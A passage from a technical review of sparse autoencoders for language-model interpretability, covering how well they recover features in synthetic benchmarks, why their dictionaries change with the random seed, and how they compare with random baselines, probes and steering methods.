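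Better inference helps less on real activations. In GPT-2 small, the extra hidden layer reduced the normalised reconstruction error from 0.062 to 0.051, with about 40 active latents both times and about the same interpretability. That encoder also had its own dictionary, trained with it, which may explain part of the improvement, since Engels and colleagues gained little on Gemma by changing only the encoder.

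### New combinations of familiar features

An encoder trained on one collection of inputs may rely on which features usually occur together. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this by making feature 1 appear only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half during the test. A simple classifier then had to predict from the latents whether feature 1's strength was above 0.5. A classifier that had learned to rely on the features that accompanied feature 1 in training would fail.

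The experiment compared several SAE designs with two versions of sparse coding. One version used the true dictionary, and the other learned its own by alternating between estimating codes and updating directions. With the true dictionary, sparse coding classified the new combinations with about 97% accuracy, whether there were 50 features or 10,000. The activations therefore still contained the information the classifier needed.

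The SAEs recovered much less, and three sweeps tested whether changing the conditions would improve recovery. The recovery score is again the average correlation between each true feature and its matched latent, where 1 means perfect recovery.

- **Training data.** With 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, sparse coding with a learned dictionary went from about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000. TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at 0.35–0.45, even with 100,000 samples, and JumpReLU fell below 0.1.
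- **Width.** When the number of features and latents grew together to 10,000, sparse coding with a learned dictionary fell to about 0.3, close to the SAEs.
- **Sparsity.** With 1,000 features, the best single latent for feature 1 came close to chance on new combinations as more features became active. Sparse coding with a learned dictionary had the same problem.

To test whether the dictionary or the encoder was at fault, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. For most designs this hardly helped. Recovery stayed at roughly 0.15–0.4, while sparse coding with its own learned dictionary reached 0.75–0.95 on the smaller problems. Most of the SAEs had learned substantially wrong directions, which better inference can't correct. With 5,000 features, sparse coding also learned poor directions. The SAE encoders were also inaccurate. With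 10 features active, the ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents and the JumpReLU SAE about 300. The TopK SAE activated the right number, but only about 3% were correct.

TopK is an exception to the conclusion that the dictionary is the main problem. With 100 features, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA using those directions reached a recovery score of 0.87 on the new combinations. TopK's own encoder levelled off at less than half that score, even on familiar combinations, so at this size the encoder was the weaker part. The paper is inconsistent about larger sizes. According to the text, TopK's advantage disappears, but according to a figure caption, its cosine similarity stays above 0.9 throughout. The conclusion is best supported for ReLU and JumpReLU.

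A more powerful encoder didn't solve the problem either. In a three-feature example, adding a hidden layer made recovery nearly perfect on combinations seen in training, but the SAE still gave the withheld combination codes that belonged to those familiar ones.

The results on width are weaker evidence than those on training data. The width sweep used 5,000 samples throughout, so with 10,000 features and 10 active at a time, each feature appeared in only about five samples. Every learned dictionary failed at that size, but possibly only because it had too little data. The sweep with up to 100,000 samples covered only 100 features. SAEs for language models train on hundreds of millions of tokens, and we can't predict from these experiments how wide dictionaries behave with that much data.

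Tests on real activations gave sparse coding a small advantage. On eight text-classification tasks, classifiers using its codes averaged 95.8% accuracy on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE. On Pythia-70M the figures were 92.4% and 92.2%. But these tasks don't withhold any combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does so for concepts in natural text. (Linear probes also struggled with new combinations in the artificial experiments.)

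### A larger and more realistic artificial world

Small artificial worlds usually leave out much of what makes language difficult, such as hierarchies and features of very unequal frequency. *SynthSAEBench* includes both, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It generates each activation in four steps:

1. Draw which features are active, with probabilities from 40% down to 0.05% and some correlations between features.
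2. Give each active feature a random strength, typically between 4 and 5.
3. Apply a hierarchy of 128 trees. A child can be active only with its parent, its strength rises and falls with the parent's, and siblings can't be active together.
4. Multiply each strength by its feature's direction and add up the results, plus a constant offset.

On average, 34 features are active in each sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who built the benchmark, estimate that its feature directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples. They deliberately made the dictionaries too narrow because language models probably have more features than any SAE has latents.

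Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, both in the directions they learned and in when their latents fired. Their best average F1 score for detecting the matching features was about 0.88. Supervised probes scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the SAEs were failing to use information that was available to a linear readout.

Matching pursuit reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. To find out why, the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, which made the directions overlap more. Explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for matching pursuit, even as its feature recovery got worse. Its flexible encoder was apparently using accidental overlaps to fit activations with the wrong latents.

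Matryoshka SAEs did the opposite, recovering features well but reconstructing poorly. With only a quarter as many latents as there are features, an ordinary SAE can lower its error by hedging. Matryoshka training probably gives up some accuracy in the full dictionary to preserve general features in the nested ones, the smallest of which had 128 latents here. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation separately. Dead latents also hurt the Matryoshka SAEs at low L0.

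Matryoshka SAEs also combined poorer reconstruction with better latents in SAEBench, so the pattern carries over to real models at least roughly. But about two thirds of the artificial features belong to a tree, which suits Matryoshka SAEs because they are designed for hierarchies. The ranking held with deeper trees and stronger correlations, though Matryoshka recovered almost none of the features in the earlier synthetic study, which had no hierarchy. Failure on the benchmark is more informative than success because the features are linear directions by construction, so an SAE's failure to find them can't be explained by the linear representation hypothesis being false.

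### Assumptions built into each design

Rankings change from one artificial world to another because every SAE design favours some arrangement of features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that one-pass encoders implicitly assume nearly perpendicular directions. If two directions are similar, activating one latent should reduce the evidence for the other, but the encoder decides on both at once. The other design choices carry assumptions too:

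| Design | Arrangement that suits it | Arrangement that causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Every input has about the same number of active features | Some inputs contain many more features than others |
| JumpReLU | Active features stand clearly above interference | Weak features look like interference |
| Matryoshka | General features contain specific ones | Features have no hierarchy |
| Matching pursuit | The strongest latent is a safe first choice | Overlapping features make the first choice wrong |

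Changing the recipe can relax an assumption, as BatchTopK does with TopK's fixed number of active latents per input. It can also replace one assumption with another. Matching pursuit, for example, allows for overlapping directions but depends on the order in which it picks latents.

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary widely, standard SAEs with the older L1 penalty learned the most accurate directions of all the designs, although every design became worse at detecting when features were active. A feature missing from one dictionary may therefore appear in a dictionary of another design trained on the same activations, so its absence from the first is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

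## Dictionaries that change with the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights. If latents match the network's own features, two runs that differ only in those starting weights should end with the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared such runs on one feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B. With 131,072 latents, only about 30% appeared in both runs. They concluded that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

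Other researchers have reported rates from under 2% to over 90%. The rates vary partly because researchers count differently and partly because their models and training recipes differ.

### Counting the latents that two runs share

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 7,005 in another. Paulo and Belrose pair latents across runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They apply it once to the encoder directions and once to the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45°. This threshold is far above chance, since two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.035.

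The one-to-one rule hardly affects the result, because most latents are paired with their nearest neighbour anyway. Requiring the encoder directions to agree as well can greatly reduce the number of matches. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. With one common setup, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% still counted as matched when the encoder directions also had to agree.

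Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field should measure consistency routinely. They report an average similarity instead of a share, and find an average of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This doesn't mean that 80% of latents are shared. If 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, the average would be 0.80 and the share 70%. If every pair had a similarity of 0.69, the average would be 0.69 and the share zero.

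The shared fraction also varies with the model and the training setup. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them across seeds. Wider dictionaries shared a smaller fraction, and the Llama SAEs were wider than the Pythia ones, so the size of the language model may not explain the lower Llama figure. TopK SAEs with more active latents also shared a smaller fraction, while longer training raised it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, which helps explain why earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 found over 90% agreement.

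Even after several SAEs have been trained, another run still yields many new latents. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given run had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted its activity well, but a second run had no similar latent.

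### Most unstable latents matter little

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, but few latents were near that average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The 75% is hard to compare with Paulo and Belrose's figures because this test ignores the encoder.

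The unstable latents fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Even then, removing unstable latents changed the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions only slightly, while removing stable ones did much more damage. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. Descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases and grammatical roles.

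The unstable latents do have some structure. Their directions spread over fewer effective dimensions than those of the stable latents, and the subspace they occupied in one run also fitted the unstable latents of other runs. This suggests that unstable latents from different runs often lie in the same region of activation space but point in different directions within it. Some of this overlap is probably chance, because the unstable latents still spread over roughly 450–500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and random subspaces that large overlap heavily.

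Gerasimov and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism in an artificial experiment with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 with generic directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can make latents unstable, though the researchers don't claim that it explains every unstable latent in a real model. In a control GPT-2 with random weights, almost no latents were stable, so the stability they found depends on what the language model has learned.

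### Massive activations and the most important latents

The latents at the very top of an importance ranking can be less stable than the rest. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the language model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 latents chosen at random. Across the whole dictionary, though, important latents were slightly more stable than unimportant ones.

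They traced it to massive activations, which are enormous values in a few dimensions that appear on a few tokens, often the first in a text. Language models use these tokens as attention sinks, which draw attention whatever the text is about. Because of the massive activations, 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of most of the models they studied lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1).

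This inflates the usual measure of reconstruction. If $w$ is the share of variance along PC1, the total error is a weighted average:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the error in the other directions is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported total. That factor was about 890 for the Qwen-2.5-7B SAE that explained 99.96% of the variance. Preprocessing can remove most of the inflation. In Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs, the median factor fell from 99 to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of tokens with the most extreme activations.

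The instability has a different cause, which a small example makes clear. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction, let $u$ be any direction perpendicular to it, and suppose the activation is $a v$. One latent that writes $v$ can reconstruct this exactly by firing at strength $a$. So can a pair of latents that write

$$0.5\,v + 0.87\,u \quad \text{and} \quad 0.5\,v - 0.87\,u$$

if both fire at strength $a$, because their sideways parts cancel. Another run may use a different perpendicular direction $u'$. The similarity between any latent in the first pair and any latent in the second is then only 0.25, so a comparison of the two runs finds no match. TopK training has no reason to prefer one solution over another as long as enough of the $k$ slots are free.

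The same cancellation makes these latents look important. Removing one of the pair leaves a squared error of $a^2$, the same as removing both. If the latents pointed 80° away from $v$ instead of 60°, removing one would leave about eight times as much squared error as removing both.

Delisle and Tan found 38–106 such latents in each dictionary, about 1% of the live ones, and at most 2.6% of them reappeared in another run. Removing only the sideways part of the top 50 latents' output reproduced 88–100% of the damage in four models, as the cancellation account predicts. The problem didn't occur in the two Gemma 2 models, where PC1 has a smaller share of the variance, or in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where its share is only 11%.

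The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure importance. When Delisle and Tan measured it by replacing a latent's activations with other nonzero values it takes, instead of with zero, 83% of the top 50 latents in GPT-2 reappeared, but still only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B.

### Two fixes for the top of the ranking

Delisle and Tan's first fix is to subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction outside PC1 also improved by up to a third, probably because a standard SAE uses nearly all of its active latents for PC1 when a massive activation occurs. With an existing dictionary, leaving latents that partly align with PC1 out of the importance ranking can improve stability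 by a similar amount.

The second fix adds a small L1 penalty on latent strengths to the TopK loss. In the example above, the pair of latents has a total strength of $2a$ and the single aligned latent has $a$, so the penalty favours the single latent. On GPT-2 the penalty raised top-50 sharing from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. But the number of partly aligned latents grew from 65 to about 1,300, and the share of them that reappeared rose from 3% to 72%. The penalty seems to have done more to make runs divide the direction the same way than to replace the divided latents with a single one.

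Making the dictionary larger did not help. Doubling its width left the number of unstable PC1 latents in GPT-2 essentially unchanged.

Neither fix makes the whole dictionary reproducible. With PC1 removed, between 44% and 68% of all live latents reappeared in another run, much as before. A stronger penalty can push this higher, at a cost. The table shows results for Pythia-1.4B, from two runs at each setting:

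| Penalty weight | Shared, top 50 | Shared, all live latents | Active latents per token | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 63% | 64 | 0.228 |
| 0.1 | 94% | 68% | 63 | 0.227 |
| 1 | 98% | 79% | 62 | 0.234 |
| 3 | 100% | 88% | 50 | 0.273 |
| 10 | 98% | 93% | 8 | 0.535 |

Some of the rise may come from unstable latents dying, since the rate includes only live ones. Still, the L1 penalty that researchers abandoned because it causes shrinkage evidently also made dictionaries more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same trade-off on GPT-2. With about 62 active latents, an SAE with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents but explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE at $k = 64$.

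### More training data

Delisle and Tan trained each SAE on only 5 million activations, which they reused about 16 times. This may have lowered their dictionary-wide rates, because stability needs much more data than reconstruction does.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. It uses the strict test, which requires encoder and decoder to agree.

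| Model and SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Most other scores barely changed. The Gemma BatchTopK reference scored only 0.007 higher than the SAEs trained on a hundredth of the data, on a scale where 1 means the reconstructions leave the language model's predictions unchanged. Researchers who stop training when such scores level off will therefore stop long before the latents have settled.

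Early in training, the SAEs had already learned rough versions of many latents. At 5 million tokens, pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of the Gemma BatchTopK latents, but hardly any of those pairs were close enough to count as matches. At 50 million tokens, the two methods gave the same partner for 83%.

These figures measure progress towards one particular dictionary, so they do not directly compare different seeds. In two of three published examples, matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from more varied data and how much from longer training. The paper describes using a fixed number of training steps and using each activation once. These descriptions seem to conflict, because 5 million activations fill far fewer batches than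 500 million.

The choice of activations given to the SAE also matters. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with a method that picks activations as far apart as possible. The second method tended to pick unusually large activations. It often produced latents that were easier to describe but made reconstruction worse.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) compares three seeds at each setting on Pythia-70M. At $k = 64$, the share of stable latents rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at 1 billion, excluding latents that matched in only one of the other two runs. Counting all latents, the stable share at 1 billion tokens was 64% at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3.4% at $k = 256$.

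Dead latents account for only part of that collapse. At $k = 256$, 69% of latents were dead, but only about 16% of the live ones were stable. Pythia-70M's activations have just 512 dimensions, so an SAE with 256 active latents can reconstruct them in many different ways. The result is probably weak evidence about $k = 256$ in a much larger model.

More training doesn't remove the problem entirely. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of latents that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8%. Gerasimov and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues suspect that this makes matches easier to find. If so, runs on independently drawn data would agree less.

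Ghosh and colleagues also prove when unlimited data would be enough for two runs to learn the same latents. The runs must share an objective, have samples that represent the activations well, and come close to the best possible solution. All the best solutions must also contain the same latents, a condition called identifiability that more data can't guarantee.

### One circle, two dictionaries

Suppose a network represents compass headings as points on a circle, and every heading is equally common. Dictionary A has four latents, pointing north, east, south and west. Dictionary B has four latents pointing north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. An ordinary ReLU encoder can reconstruct every heading perfectly with either one:

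| Heading | Latents that fire in A | Latents that fire in B |
|---|---|---|
| North | north 1 | north-east 0.71, north-west 0.71 |
| Halfway from north to north-east | north 0.92, east 0.38 | north-east 0.92, north-west 0.38 |
| North-east | north 0.71, east 0.71 | north-east 1 |

Over the whole circle, the two dictionaries have the same reconstruction error (zero), the same average number of active latents and the same average sum of activations, so neither a TopK rule nor an L1 penalty can distinguish them. An automated description would fit A's latents as well as B's. No training recipe can determine from reconstruction alone which set the network uses, and the network may well use neither, since nothing in the example makes those headings special.

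The usual matching test would miss this difference, because north and north-east have a similarity of 0.707, just above the threshold. It would detect a similar difference in four dimensions, where one dictionary can use the axes and their opposites, and another can use four perpendicular directions with coordinates of ±½ and their opposites. No latent in the first dictionary then has a similarity above 0.5 with any latent in the second.

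Uneven data can break the tie between A and B. If nearly all headings were due north, east, south or west, A would need one active latent where B needs two, so a sparsity penalty would favor A. A training recipe can also break the tie by an arbitrary convention, such as starting every run from the same weights, but the resulting agreement between runs would not be evidence about the network.

Archetypal SAEs keep each latent's direction within the range of real activations, but their stability appears to come from starting every run from the same cluster centres, according to *Ablating Archetypes* (2026). On Pythia-160M, disagreement between runs was 0.200 for plain TopK SAEs with random starts, 0.170 for archetypal SAEs, and 0.112 for plain TopK SAEs that started from the shared cluster centres. On a vision model, the shared start cut disagreement from 0.433 to 0.068.

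It isn't clear how much of the instability in real dictionaries comes from ambiguity like that of the circle. Lim and colleagues found that latents with closer neighbours were more likely to reappear in other runs. A latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary was the best single predictor of whether it would reappear. If this ambiguity were the main cause, latents with many close neighbours should be the least stable, as the researchers had expected, because a crowded region offers more ways to choose directions. Matched latents also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidate had almost no correlation, so the matches were not just nearby directions within a shared region.

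### What a guarantee would require

Classical theory gives conditions under which a sparse code is unique, but they are too strict for SAEs. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reviews some of these conditions, including one that requires the overlap between any two latents to be below $1/(k-1)$. At $k = 64$, that limit is about 0.016, less than half the average overlap between random directions in 512 dimensions.

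In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) relax these conditions. Their theorem covers two SAEs trained on the same distribution of activations and guarantees that their latents and activation strengths nearly agree, apart from order and sign, if four things hold:

- Both SAEs reconstruct nearly every activation with a small error.
- The latents that fire on any two inputs, taken together, are close to perpendicular.
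- Latents occur in varied combinations, so that no two of them always fire together.
- Within each combination, the strengths vary over a continuous range.

The second condition is a version of the restricted isometry property. If $S$ is the set of latents that fire on either of two inputs, and $D_S$ holds their directions, then for any strengths $z$ on those latents

$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2 \le \|D_S z\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2$$

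with a small $\delta$. The compass dictionaries fail this test. A north-easterly and a south-westerly heading together use all four latents of A, and equal strengths on north and south cancel to zero.

The condition can be checked on a trained SAE because it is required only for combinations that occur. But the theorem's bound on the difference between the two SAEs shrinks to zero only as the reconstruction error does, and SAEs for language models have considerable reconstruction error. For those SAEs, the theorem is more useful as a guide to what a training recipe should aim for than as a guarantee that two runs will agree.

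Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable activations, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct equally well and still activate different latents on the same input. In their measurements on Pythia-160M, matched latents in two TopK runs had an average similarity of 0.81, but only about 40% of the latents active on an input in either run were active in both.

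### Recipes that make runs agree more

Nelson and colleagues tried three changes aimed at the theorem's conditions. They let latents take negative strengths, so that one latent can replace two opposite ones. They added a penalty that pushes latents that are active together towards being perpendicular. They also gave the encoder several steps instead of one. On artificial data with independently drawn directions, the three changes together raised the overlap in active latents from 11% to nearly 100%.

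On Pythia-160M, the first change alone raised the overlap from 40% to 63%, and each of the others then lowered it. The version with all three changes had the lowest reconstruction error but an overlap of only 38%. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low overlap to the difficulty of training this version, since the encoder found good solutions on artificial data.

Jedryszek and Crook used a simpler method, a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that passed the strict test in different runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, at $k = 40$ the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents live, so the number of shared latents rose less steeply than the share, from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they haven't compared the penalised SAEs with ordinary ones of that size. Their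 unpenalised SAEs were also unusually unstable. Fewer than 10% of latents had a decoder match, while Lim and colleagues found a majority stable in the same model at $k = 64$ and $k = 128$.

The surviving latents seemed more useful for steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. Among latents with a valid description, the steering success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the penalised SAE. However, all 300 latents sampled from the ordinary SAE had a valid description, compared with only 185 of the 300 from the penalised SAE.

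*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) requires each latent's encoder direction $w_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ to satisfy $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$ throughout training. In ordinary SAEs, many latents have a product near zero, so they read one direction and write a nearly unrelated one. These latents were less likely to reappear in another run. The constraint made dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B more similar across seeds and nearly eliminated dead latents, without worsening reconstruction. These runs used 50 million tokens, when ordinary dictionaries are still changing quickly, so the method may partly work by speeding up convergence. Comparing seeds after a billion tokens would show whether the advantage lasts.

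Researchers can also train several SAEs and keep the latents they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and its latents were more stable. This training made some of the latents less stable again, which suggests that unstable directions help reconstruction a little.

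Lim and colleagues trained a classifier for people who can train only one dictionary. It uses six statistics from that dictionary to predict which latents would reappear in other runs. On Pythia-70M, it ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time. When the same classifier was applied to GPT-2 small, after rescaling the statistics, it was right 77% of the time.

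## Dictionaries that do no better than random or simple baselines

A dictionary that misses features and changes with the random seed may still be worth training if it does something simpler methods can't. Researchers have compared trained SAEs with SAEs that had little chance to learn, and with simple methods on practical tasks. The trained SAEs often outperformed these baselines by less than expected, and often did worse than the simple methods on practical tasks.

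### Dictionaries for networks that learned nothing

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Automated interpretability scores for the SAEs' latents were similar to those for trained models, as were most other quality scores.

An SAE can find interpretable latents in a random network because the network's activations still depend on the text. Different words produce different activations, so a latent can fire on one particular word, and a description of that latent will be accurate. A high interpretability score therefore shows that a latent tracks something in the text, but not that the network learned to represent it. Seed stability better distinguishes learned representations from unlearned ones. In the random-weight GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues used as a control,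 almost no latents reappeared from one run to the next.

### Freezing half of the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and instead stopped part of the SAE from learning. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent writes a fixed random direction, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
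- **Frozen encoder.** Each latent reads a fixed random direction, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

Each version has 73,728 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens, using a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives average scores over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents. The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the one or five latents that best predict a labelled concept, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing test swaps latent values, which is meant to change one fact without changing others, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

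| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but they use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline comes close to the fully trained SAE on all of them. In all 30 comparisons, which covered two models and three layers, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance. It was significantly better at single-latent probing in 21 comparisons and at causal editing in 20.

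The frozen decoder in the table used directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so it isn't entirely random either. With directions drawn evenly from the whole space, it explained only 43% of the variance.

The soft-frozen baseline is the most impressive, but it allows a lot of learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any starting direction, so these latents can't match features closely, but they can still move much closer to them. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of 0.31 to a perpendicular direction, and under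 that limit the SAE explained 69% of the variance and scored 0.68 on editing.

Comparing dictionaries trained from different seeds should easily expose soft-freezing, though nobody has reported this test. If latents from two runs start in unrelated directions and both move as far as soft-freezing allows towards the same feature, their cosine similarity is only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match.

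Ordinary SAEs can also score well early in training, while their decoders are still close to initialization. In one JumpReLU run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with a final value of 0.86, but most decoder directions had hardly moved. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' finding that scores level off long before latents stop changing.

The same paper contains the synthetic study in which TopK recovered 99.9% of the features and Matryoshka almost none when all features were equally common. When some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

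Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a claim that SAEs fail as a method. The results fit that reading, since the baselines show that a good score on these tests is weak evidence of a good dictionary, without showing that full training adds nothing.

### Tests that ignore half of the SAE

The frozen decoders did so well partly because some tests don't use the decoder. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, deliberately damaged a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents and ran six of the SAEBench tests on it. One version kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder directions, so each latent wrote another latent's direction. A second version had random weights throughout, with a threshold that kept the number of active latents the same.

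| Test | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing on a larger set of tasks, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

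Shuffling the decoder made the SAE useless for reconstruction but left the first three scores unchanged, because those tests depend only on which latents fire and how strongly. Freezing the decoder should therefore do little harm to these scores. The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for these tests, and it did clearly worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability, while fully trained BatchTopK latents averaged 0.90.

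The random SAE scored lower than the intact one on every test, so the benchmark can distinguish a trained SAE from one that learned nothing. But the random SAE still scored about 0.74 on probing, achieving about two thirds of the intact SAE's advantage over guessing (0.244 of 0.358) without any training. With thousands of latents to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any label by chance, and a wider dictionary offers more latents.

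Causal editing does use the decoder, and its score collapsed when Chanin shuffled the directions. The score fell less in the frozen-weight study because the rest of the SAE could adapt to the random half. Scores on the test also vary little in some layers. In a later layer of Gemma 2 2B, a fully trained SAE scored 0.51 and every frozen version scored at least 0.49.

### Probes, prompts and steering

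An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. They could still help a classifier by making a concept easier to find when labelled examples are few or unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing classifiers trained on SAE latents with logistic regression on the raw activations, using scarce data, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. According to Chanin's summary of the results, the SAE classifiers did worse in all of these conditions.

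In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues found that steering with SAE latents worked less well than either prompting the model or steering with the difference-in-means method. That method subtracts the average activation on texts without the target concept from the average on texts with it, so it needs labelled texts but no dictionary.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAE-based classifiers did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training data. The team announced in the same report that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. This result carries some extra weight because the team had built Gemma Scope and had good reason to want SAEs to work.

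These comparisons favour the simple methods in one respect, because the researcher names the concept and supplies examples, which lets a probe optimise directly for it. An SAE has to divide a limited dictionary among everything in the activations, and its training doesn't take into account which concept will be tested. Better SAE training could narrow the gap, but is unlikely to make SAEs reliably outperform the simple methods when labels are plentiful.

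### Concepts that nobody labelled

Researchers can only train a probe for a concept they have already thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue on these grounds that SAEs are poor tools for acting on known concepts but good tools for discovering unknown ones, and that this distinction separates most of the negative results from the positive ones.

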